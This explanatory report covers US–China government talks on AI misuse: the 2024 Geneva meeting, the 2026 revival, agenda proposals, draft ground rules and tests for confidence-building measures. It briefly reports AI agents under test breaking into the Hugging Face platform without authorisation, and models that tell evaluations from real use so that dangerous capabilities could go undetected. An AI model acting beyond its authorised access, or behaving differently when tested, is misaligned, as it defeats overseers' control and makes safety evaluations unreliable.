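# Government talks on AI misuse: ground rules, and whether states should disclose AI capabilities to one another

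## What governments are trying to settle

In government talks on AI misuse, states try to agree on how to keep criminals, terrorists and one another from using advanced AI to do serious harm. The main participants are the United States and China, which held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, went more than two years without another, and agreed in 2026 to start again. Such meetings have almost no rules yet. States have not settled which questions one side may ask, what the other side must answer, or how much weight to give the answers. The hardest question is whether a government should tell a rival what the AI systems on its territory can do.

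A government may learn from a company on its soil that a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. A rival state's banks and hospitals run much of the same software. If the government warns the rival, repairs can begin, but the rival also learns how far ahead the other side is and what might be worth copying. Saying nothing protects the lead, but the rival may then hear of the model from the press, or through an attack carried out with it, and draw its own conclusions about why no warning came. Washington came close to this position in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the talks.

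Each state also has to believe what its rival tells it. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Americans are no more trusting of Beijing, which says its AI strategy is to apply the technology across industry, not to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said people in his field find this hard to believe and wonder whether China is hiding an AGI programme. Governments have agreed no definition of AGI, which here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

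### Which harms count as misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a state or anyone else, to cause serious harm. Intent separates misuse from other ways AI can go wrong, and it helps to distinguish four cases.

Criminals and terrorists are the familiar misusers of AI. A gang, for example, might have a model write its fraud messages or malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 independent experts, treats scams, fraud and blackmail with AI as well documented, though there is still little systematic data on how common they are. States can misuse AI too. According to security analyses by AI companies, state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, so the public evidence depends largely on what those companies see and choose to publish.

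In an accident, nobody intends harm. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, uses "accident" to mean a malfunction. One example would be a warning system that reports an attack that is not happening. Finally, an AI system may pursue a task by means its operators never authorised. In July 2026, for example, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) adds that an open-source Chinese model helped to contain the incident.

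The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The fraud gang and the state-run cyber operation are both malicious use, the category that belongs in talks on misuse. The false warning and the OpenAI agents are malfunctions, which include unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks, such as the loss of entry-level jobs or of people's habit of thinking for themselves, come from wide adoption. They have no culprit, and governments can discuss them without giving away many secrets. Xiao, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University, suggests that this may make them the easiest topic on which to show goodwill.

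Talks on misuse cannot entirely ignore malfunctions, because a malfunction can look like an attack to outsiders. Xiao argues that a government with little time and little trust could easily mistake an unintended AI cyber action for a deliberate one and retaliate. The argument rests on plausibility rather than an actual case. But if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of a commercial platform, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that nobody had sent them.

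A more awkward question is whether misuse includes attacks by states. When Xiao applies the three groups to the US–China talks, malicious use becomes "misuse by nonstate actors", which leaves out state-associated attackers. The chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the work of a China-hosted forum with contributors from many countries, lists "Misuse and Criminal Risks" as one of five areas and excludes military uses from its scope. Starting with nonstate actors is sensible because two rival governments can both want to stop a fraud ring, but it leaves out the other government, which each has most cause to worry about. Xiao's own proposals go somewhat beyond nonstate actors.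 They include protected categories of critical infrastructure and a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber activities, both of which would mean little unless the two states followed them too.

Definitions also determine what a government has to report. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes consequences such as injury, disruption to infrastructure or property loss. The software-breaking model described above has so far hurt nobody, so its existence is not an incident under that definition, and a government that had promised to report incidents would not have to mention it.

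### Why AI is harder to declare than missiles

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do when competent people try to get the most out of it, including things its developer doesn't offer to users. In an example from Shoker and colleagues, a model's ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give the details of building a bomb is a safeguard. An official who learns that a rival's public chatbot refuses dangerous requests learns something about its safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them.

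Capability disclosure means that one government tells another what AI systems under its jurisdiction can do, or how it knows. A government can share one without the other. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Washington expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would cover methods and would not require either side to share test results.

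Very little of traditional arms control carries over to AI, because it developed around objects that a government owns and an inspector can count. Shoker and colleagues list some of the older practices: states exchanged data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, invited foreign observers to military exercises and allowed on-site monitoring. A state that declares its missiles knows how many it has because it bought them, and the count stays accurate until it builds or scraps some.

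Private companies hold most of the knowledge about AI capabilities. Shoker and colleagues point out that most developers of large general-purpose models are not governments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap": people in companies, universities and specialist groups understand the frontier risks, while governments have the authority to make policy and handle a crisis. A government may therefore not know what there is to disclose. It must first get the facts from its own companies, through legal requirements or voluntary cooperation, and a company that wants to sell a product or avoid regulation may describe its model in ways that serve those aims.

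The companies do not always know what their models can do either. Engineers choose a missile's range when they design it, but developers find out what a model can do after they train it, often only through safety evaluations and "red teaming", in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses and dangerous uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Benchmark scores often overstate practical usefulness, but models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Test results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A government that declares in good faith that its models cannot do something therefore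 knows only that its testers did not get the models to do it with the tools and time they had.

Even an honest declaration of this kind quickly goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that by the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A statement about coding agents made at the start of 2025 would have been badly outdated by the end of the year.

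AI models can also be copied. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and after that nobody can recall them. Users can then remove the model's safeguards more easily and run it where no one monitors them. Keeping the weights secret helps, but competitors can still "distil" a model by training another system to reproduce its performance. The Los Angeles Times reported that in April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. Counting copies is therefore close to pointless, and a disclosure about one company's model may before long describe models in many hands. Keeping a capability secret is worth less if it will soon spread anyway, and warning others about it becomes more urgent.

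The last difference concerns how the receiving government interprets the information. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder then repairs it or uses it to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such help. A government that tells a rival its model can find flaws in the rival's systems may mean this as an offer of help, but the rival has good grounds to take it as a threat.

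### Talks, promises and proof

Diplomats distinguish official talks (Track 1), in which delegates speak for their governments and can commit them, from unofficial talks (Track 2). Unofficial talks bring together scientists, former officials and company staff, who cannot make commitments but can speak more freely about what they know. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which gather scientific experts, are an ongoing example. Xiao holds that such groups have already worked through many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles to official progress are political. The 2024 talks in Switzerland give that view some support. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to US export controls. But they also recalled that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. That is a disagreement about the risk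 itself, which better political relations would not necessarily resolve.

The talks may produce a norm or a treaty. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, with no legal force, while a treaty binds the states that join it under international law. Governments that distrust each other often start with a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that reduces one state's uncertainty about what another is doing, can do or intends. Shoker and colleagues favour such measures for AI because they take less bargaining than a treaty, draw in governments that would not stake their full credibility on one, and can change as the technology does. Governments can also discard them more easily, which is part of their appeal to a cautious state but a good reason for its rival not to rely on them too heavily.

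An agreement without legal force depends a good deal on its wording, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced their talks under different names. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical. The difference may be only one of vocabulary, but a lawyer would want to know whether an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" are the same thing before anyone had to report one.

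Disclosure is a government's statement about its capabilities, while verification is a rival's check of that statement by means that do not depend on the government's word. Without checks, a false disclosure can be as easy to make as a true one. Checking requires some openness, and Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require too much transparency about national capabilities. They are even more reluctant to limit their own capabilities without guarantees that their adversaries will do the same. A government may therefore want proof from its rival but be unwilling to supply any itself.

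Many governments would also struggle to supply this evidence even if they were willing. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries up to August 2026 and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment uses only public information, so a country that keeps its testing programme secret would look less prepared than it is. But a government that cannot check its own companies' claims has little evidence to give a rival.

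### Timeline, May 2024 to November 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In November 2024, in Peru, the two governments reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates President Trump's visit to Beijing to 13–15 May 2026. During the visit, he and President Xi agreed to open government talks on AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the two presidents set up these talks and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

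## Setting the agenda, the delegations and the rules of the room

Before rival governments can discuss AI misuse, officials have to decide what the talks will cover, whether other disputes may come up, who attends, what the main terms mean and what each side may do with what it hears. The United States and China left most of this open before their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting went badly, and most of the later proposals for US–China talks try to avoid the same result.

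### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi called for the talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. American officials then set a loose agenda. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024), they planned to discuss the technical risks of advanced AI, each country's way of handling them and the role of international governance. They would not tell reporters whether nuclear command was among the topics, and they expected no joint statement. They ruled out cooperating with China on frontier research or negotiating over American "technology protection policies", which include the limits on selling advanced chips to China.

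The delegations met on 14 May. The Japan Times (2024) reported seven hours of talks in a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials from the foreign affairs, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

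Several American analysts blame the outcome on a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same explanation. It seems too simple, because three of the Chinese agencies present deal mainly with technology and both leaders of the American delegation held policy jobs.

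Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more convincing explanation. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, and the ministries with technical knowledge supported it. Beijing seems to have treated the dialogue as one pillar of a relationship it wanted to stabilise, much as it had treated climate talks. Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. People able to compare notes on testing models may well have attended, but on the Chinese side they did not lead the talks.

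That helps to explain how export controls came to dominate the talks. Runaway AI seemed academic to the Chinese side partly because, as Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times, it had little to do with how they saw AI spreading in China. The chip controls were a concrete grievance. Officials from the Commerce Department, which runs those controls, were at the table, so the Chinese could complain directly to the people responsible, even though those officials had announced in advance that the subject was closed.

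Each government published its own summary the next day. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the United States had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the White House gave no examples. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, as translated by Geopolitechs, also described the talks as constructive. The ministry called for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and reported that China had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions. The two governments agreed on little beyond the view that AI brings opportunities and risks.

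Center later gave a harsher account in an NPR interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He says that the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously, while the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He was there, but he was also one of the two people responsible for the American side. There was no joint statement, so outsiders have little to check his account against. Even the meeting's subject is unclear, since MacCarthy and Schonander write that it focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary mentions.

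The presidents reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima that November, so Geneva may have been more useful than it looked. But the officials did not meet again after Geneva. Within a week of the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. According to Fudan University, the second round never made it onto the agenda after Trump took office.

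### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments agreed to try again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but they described the plan differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the visit that they would set up "a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. China confirmed the agreement on 19 May, several days after Trump had left. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who said that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments but did not name any topics for it.

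Trump was lukewarm. In a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he said he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor.

The researchers at Fudan read Bessent's focus on non-state actors as a diplomatic way to move the conversation from rivalry between the two states to a shared threat, such as criminals who use a frontier model to attack the financial system. Bessent made this harder to accept when he also said that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the protocol was meant to stop terrorists or to settle whose rules everyone else would follow.

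The phrase "get hold of these models" raises a further difficulty. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source, so terrorists can download them too. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models. The public record doesn't show whether he meant that.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by the research group Concordia AI, found no detail on scope in the Chinese announcement and no settled format. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had talked of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda than Bessent's. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm this. In early September, well after that period, Xiao wrote that Beijing had still not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives,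 and that this left the United States to shape many of the items.

### How much to attempt

The most demanding proposals would limit what both countries build. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would keep export controls out of the talks. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published for the September 2026 dialogue, the Center for American Progress asks the two governments to consider slowing the most advanced AI development. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither country is ready for that, though they see plenty to discuss.

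McGuire's plan would probably have failed in Geneva. The Chinese delegation came to complain about limits on its AI industry, and the plan would have added more without easing any. It would also limit the Americans, and limits on both sides may be the only kind Beijing could accept. But a country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to slow down, and its rival will suspect that any limit is meant to keep it behind.

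Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes that the two governments build a mechanism for managing crises and agree on red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, list the subjects he would include: AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, theft of models and use by non-state actors. Unlike Bessent's protocol, this would cover what the two states do to each other, but it would also bring in some of their worst disputes. Washington could easily use a session on model theft to press its accusations about distillation, much as China complains about chips.

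MacCarthy and Schonander propose much more limited talks, in which officials would meet regularly to share ways of testing models and reducing a few risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions or aim for a treaty, or even for shared norms. Red lines might come later, after trust had grown.

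However, the Americans had already ruled out negotiation before Geneva. They promised an exchange of views with no agreements to sign, and the conversation still turned to export controls. A delegation can air a grievance even when there is nothing to negotiate. The rest of the proposal might have made a difference: a fixed list of technical subjects, specialists on both sides, and enough meetings for them to get past their opening statements.

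Matt Sheehan favors "parallel" action, in which each government would adopt safety tests or hold back a dangerous model because it thought this wise, and would tell the other what it was doing. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the nuclear understanding as an example. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce that humans would control nuclear weapons, but neither made its own policy depend on the other's. This approach would have suited the Geneva talks better than a bargain, since China would have had nothing to exchange for chips. Its weakness is that a government gets no leverage from its own restraint, so neither side has much reason to adopt a safety measure that is expensive and mainly protects foreigners.

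Chinese scholars have made their own proposals, which do not commit Beijing. Xiao wants to start with misuse by non-state actors and a joint technical working group that meets regularly. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to join the nuclear understanding, and working out which uses of AI in nuclear command are acceptable. He thinks a complete ban on such uses is unrealistic. For civilian AI, he suggests a common way to classify risks, so that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers". According to Concordia AI's summary of her views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods if the exchange is reciprocal, confined to high-risk subjects and open to developing countries. She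 also says China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone.

These plans are fairly close to the modest American ones, which is encouraging. But Sun's full list also includes unemployment, climate forecasting, peacekeeping and the ethics of human identity. If the one-day talks in Geneva had covered all of these topics, they would have produced even less than they did.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gathered some evidence on which subjects could survive in such talks. He asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six participants in unofficial AI safety talks, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix security holes in open-source software a better than even chance of meaningful progress. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic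 about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

Three of those four top-ranked items did not pass the former officials' test of feasibility. They ranked high because of their importance or the second group's optimism. The sample was also very small, with thirteen people drawn from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, and the negotiators included no Chinese official. Still, the people who had sat through such meetings expected the least from them.

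The case for trying again is better than it was in 2024. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's. Center also sees more Chinese researchers taking such risks seriously, and thinks that having several capable models has given Beijing confidence. But The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year, so an exchange of test results would begin with uneven material.

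### Keeping other disputes out

Nearly all the American proposals would keep export controls out of the AI talks. Singer rejects "chips for safety", a trade in which Washington would sell China better chips in return for safety commitments. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic officials who already discuss them elsewhere. The argument is that reducing the risk of a catastrophe shouldn't depend on chip sales, and that delegations allowed to bargain over chips will spend their time doing that.

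This separation looks less neutral from Beijing. The export controls are already in force, so a rule against discussing them favours the country that imposed them. The researchers at Fudan go further and call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue. This test is easier to verify because China can see whether an export licence arrives, but it cannot easily tell whether Washington means what it says about safety in a working group.

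Many in Beijing also suspect that the safety talks are a kind of export control. The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technology. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the US government not use the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see this as a way to hold back its companies. They would also leave out Chinese access to American models, which has been a contentious issue since Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

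Xiao suggests a practical compromise in which the two governments would avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. This would constrain them little if meetings were rare and short. If meetings became frequent, either side could delay an unwelcome measure by asking for another meeting. Kimmel describes American critics who already think China uses drawn-out negotiations to keep things as they are.

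An agreement to separate the subjects also has to hold during a crisis. Kimmel recalls that after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military and law enforcement dialogues and climate talks that had no direct connection with the visit. An AI dialogue would be an obvious thing for a government to cancel when it wants to show anger.

### Who should attend

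MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both technical specialists and senior politicians, because specialists can compare tests but cannot commit a government, while politicians can commit one but also bring other issues between the countries into the talks. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and Triolo's reply that political rank "only helps" if each side also brings real cyber, AI and intelligence expertise.

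The American choice of leader has the same problem, because it is hard to keep trade out of talks that the chief trade negotiator leads. Fudan's researchers note that Bessent was both the chief economic negotiator and the American representative for the AI dialogue. Xiao adds that Bessent later floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies over the alleged copying of American models. Yet *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop drafted with an AI model called Astra, picks Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng because they carry political weight and can connect AI to the wider relationship. Under the plan, the White House science office would coordinate much of the technical work. Meetings would take place quarterly in a neutral country, with working groups active in between.

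Bishop's working groups could fix what went wrong in Geneva if specialists chair them. The senior officials would open the meeting, deal with complaints and leave. The specialists would then meet without anyone who had the authority to discuss chips.

Many of the best specialists work for companies. Singer wants the US government to consult developers before each exchange, partly so that officials don't accidentally give away trade secrets, but he warns that the companies have their own interests. Kimmel would begin with a public call for comments, as the US government did for its new Board of Trade with China. This would take little effort and show officials what they don't know, although few companies would describe a dangerous capability in a public comment.

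### What counts as misuse

Delegations can agree on a sentence and still disagree about what it forbids. Kimmel gives the example of President Xi's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable" and for the prevention of "malicious use". An American may read these words as being about protecting users. In Chinese policy they can also mean protecting domestic technology and national security against foreigners. Translations of the Geneva record also differ slightly. Geopolitechs reports that China objected to American "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's website, has "restrictions and repression".

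Officials could build on the unofficial talks on AI and security that Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held since October 2019. There have been 14 rounds, which, as Xiao and colleagues report, have produced three reports on terminology. But defining terms cannot settle whether a government has broken a commitment, and the best precedent for that problem comes from cyber diplomacy.

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Kimmel quotes the pledge as an example of a promise that sounds good but nobody can enforce. It was deliberately limited to theft for commercial gain, which the United States said it did not practise and wanted China to stop. A state could still break into a rival's defence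 ministry, or steal a company's designs for its own armed forces.

The two governments backed the pledge with a ministerial dialogue. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security met a senior Chinese security official in Washington in December 2015, and two more rounds followed in 2016. The governments also agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases. The arrangement was better designed than the Geneva talks because it had one subject, regular meetings and ministers responsible for the police work involved.

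Whether the pledge worked is still disputed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful intrusions by China-based groups. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so Xi's military reforms or American indictments of Chinese officers could explain part of it. Another company, CrowdStrike, said within weeks of the agreement that it had caught hackers linked to the Chinese state trying to enter American technology and pharmaceutical firms. By late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency had said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington believes in hindsight that its cyber agreements with Beijing put American companies at a disadvantage.

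The 2015 pledge may have reduced one kind of spying for a while, or it may have recorded a change already under way. The evidence fits both. Either way, the pledge's definition made violations hard to prove. An investigator may be able to trace an intrusion to a group and the group to a state, but proving a breach also requires showing why the state wanted the files. Kimmel observes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

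Bessent's protocol would define misuse by the actor instead of the purpose, which has a similar weakness. A state can hire criminals, tolerate them or pose as them, and the other side would then have to prove the state's connection to the attack. A definition based on the act would be easier to apply, such as a ban on using AI to disable hospital systems, regardless of who does it or why. Governments may resist such a definition because it would also bind their own cyber forces.

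### A specimen set of ground rules

A first set of rules for the US–China talks could be short:

1. The talks cover AI-enabled cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and ways to test models for both. If a delegation raises another subject, the other side names the channel where it belongs, and the meeting moves on.
2. Neither government publicly attributes a statement to the other's delegates or passes it beyond a list of agencies exchanged in advance. The two leaders sign a brief record of each meeting.
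3. Neither government uses what it learns in the talks as grounds for sanctions, export restrictions or action against the people who took part. Each stays free to act on information that it obtained independently.
4. Each side names a technical lead, who chairs the technical sessions and attends every meeting.

Under the agenda limit, both governments would give up something they wanted in 2024. China could no longer spend the meeting on chips, and the United States could not use it to accuse China of misusing AI for surveillance. Beijing would have little reason to respect the limit unless the United States seriously discussed export controls in the other channel. The limit would also keep some serious dangers, such as autonomous weapons, off the agenda until the two sides agreed to add them.

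Confidentiality would help officials admit gaps in what they know, but it would also make the talks harder to defend at home. In Semafor, Senator Richard Blumenthal says he would be wary of an AI channel with China because it would probably involve theft of intellectual property, and a government that cannot describe what it said will struggle to reassure him. Allies, whom American officials consulted at length before Geneva, would also have questions. The list of agencies would therefore need an exception for allied governments, and each exception makes a leak more likely and harder to trace. A signed record would at least prevent another argument over what happened, like the one about Geneva.

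The promise about sanctions is the hardest to keep. If a Chinese official mentioned that a company had trained a model on smuggled chips, the US government would have to prove that any later penalty rested on other evidence, perhaps by revealing an intelligence source. A dishonest delegation could disclose a violation on purpose to make it awkward to punish. The promise would also bind only the administration that made it, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that members of Congress are already seeking tougher controls by law. Bessent is in charge of both the talks and the Treasury, which administers sanctions, so Beijing would have to believe that one part of his department was ignoring what another part had heard.

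Rules can't make an engineer forget a useful technique, so delegates also need limits on what they say. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, but not the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that could make it more dangerous. These limits make the exchange safer but less informative, because delegates often need the details to judge whether a test is any good.

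Individual experts face risks that governments do not. Xiao wants meetings, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree openly without endangering their institutions, their companies or their future travel. The third rule's protection for participants addresses these risks, but it would require border and security agencies to honour a promise made by diplomats.

Naming a technical lead is the simplest remedy for the problem at the Geneva talks, but it would take time from scarce staff. Xiao notes that both governments still have to build much of their expertise in AI safety. The few officials who understand how to test a frontier model would have to spend part of their time preparing for meetings with a rival, while companies at home kept releasing models for them to test.

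## Testing whether a measure builds confidence

Officials who have settled an agenda will soon face a list of proposed confidence-building measures, a term governments and researchers have used for telephone hotlines, troop inspections, published AI strategies and academic conferences. Some of these change what a rival government believes, while others mostly give the two sides something to announce. Both governments have few people who understand frontier AI, so they need a way to identify the useful measures before committing staff time to any of them.

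### What counts as a confidence-building measure

The broadest definition in the AI literature comes from the 2023 OpenAI and Berkeley workshop. Shoker and colleagues define confidence-building measures as "measures that address, prevent, or resolve uncertainties among states". A measure may be formal or informal, one state may take it alone, and companies or other private bodies may carry it out. The workshop sorted its proposals into four categories:

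- communication and coordination, such as hotlines
- observation and verification, such as flights over another country's bases
- cooperation and integration, such as joint exercises
- transparency, such as published test results

The workshop adapted these categories from a United Nations list of five. That list, set out in *Military Confidence-Building Measures* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also includes military constraints and training, and has no separate category for transparency. Leaving out training made little difference, since the workshop counted table-top exercises as a form of training. The missing constraints matter more, because hardly anything the workshop proposed would require a state to stop doing something.

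Arms control specialists usually use the term more narrowly. UNODA's definition covers procedures that involve "national defence organizations", which would exclude an AI company's safety report. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, uses a standard UN definition: planned procedures to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. Puscas adds that these procedures only work if states develop and apply them jointly.

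*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS, an American security think tank, links confidence-building measures to preventing unintended wars. It follows the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in listing four kinds of measure: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Horowitz and Scharre treat arms control as a separate category because it means agreeing to give up a weapon or a way of using it. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, emphasizes information and describes a class of arrangements for sharing it and increasing transparency.

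The narrower definitions don't fit talks on AI misuse well because they concern wars between states, whereas the American proposals of 2026 began with criminals and terrorists. If American and Chinese police exchange samples of AI-written fraud messages, they may catch more criminals, but neither government learns much about the other. The exchange starts to build confidence when it settles a doubt that one government has about its rival. For example, if China arrests a gang after an American tip, Washington has some evidence that Beijing does not protect that gang.

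### Four questions

A useful test can start from the workshop's definition and account for the problems with earlier measures. One modest proposal to test is that each government publish an annual statement confirming that developers on its territory check, before release, whether their most powerful models can help with cyberattacks.

**Does the other side learn something new from the measure?** A measure can't reduce uncertainty without providing new information. The annual statement would add very little if the leading companies already published their test results. It would be more useful if it included the name of the responsible agency or the number of releases that agency had delayed.

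**Can the other side observe it?** In 2013 a group of UN experts on outer space suggested asking, for every measure, who could confirm that a state had carried it out, and how. Confirming this is difficult with AI. An article in Lawfare notes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. CNAS suggests partly solving this for military drones by writing rules about what a drone does in public view, since outsiders cannot inspect its code. That approach would not work for the annual statement, because nobody abroad can see whether a test took place in a company's laboratory.

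**Would a state with hostile plans find it harder to comply?** *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Framing Paper* (Puscas, 2022) lists deception and selective implementation among the common problems. A government that intended to attack its rival with AI would also want to test its models for cyber skills, probably more thoroughly than anyone else. It could sign the annual statement truthfully, so the statement would not help the rival tell a peaceful government from a dangerous one.

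**Does the measure survive a bad year in relations?** Puscas also warns that states change course when their domestic politics change. A measure that works only when two governments are friendly will fail when they need it. A published statement is easy to keep up during a quarrel but also easy to drop, and few people would notice.

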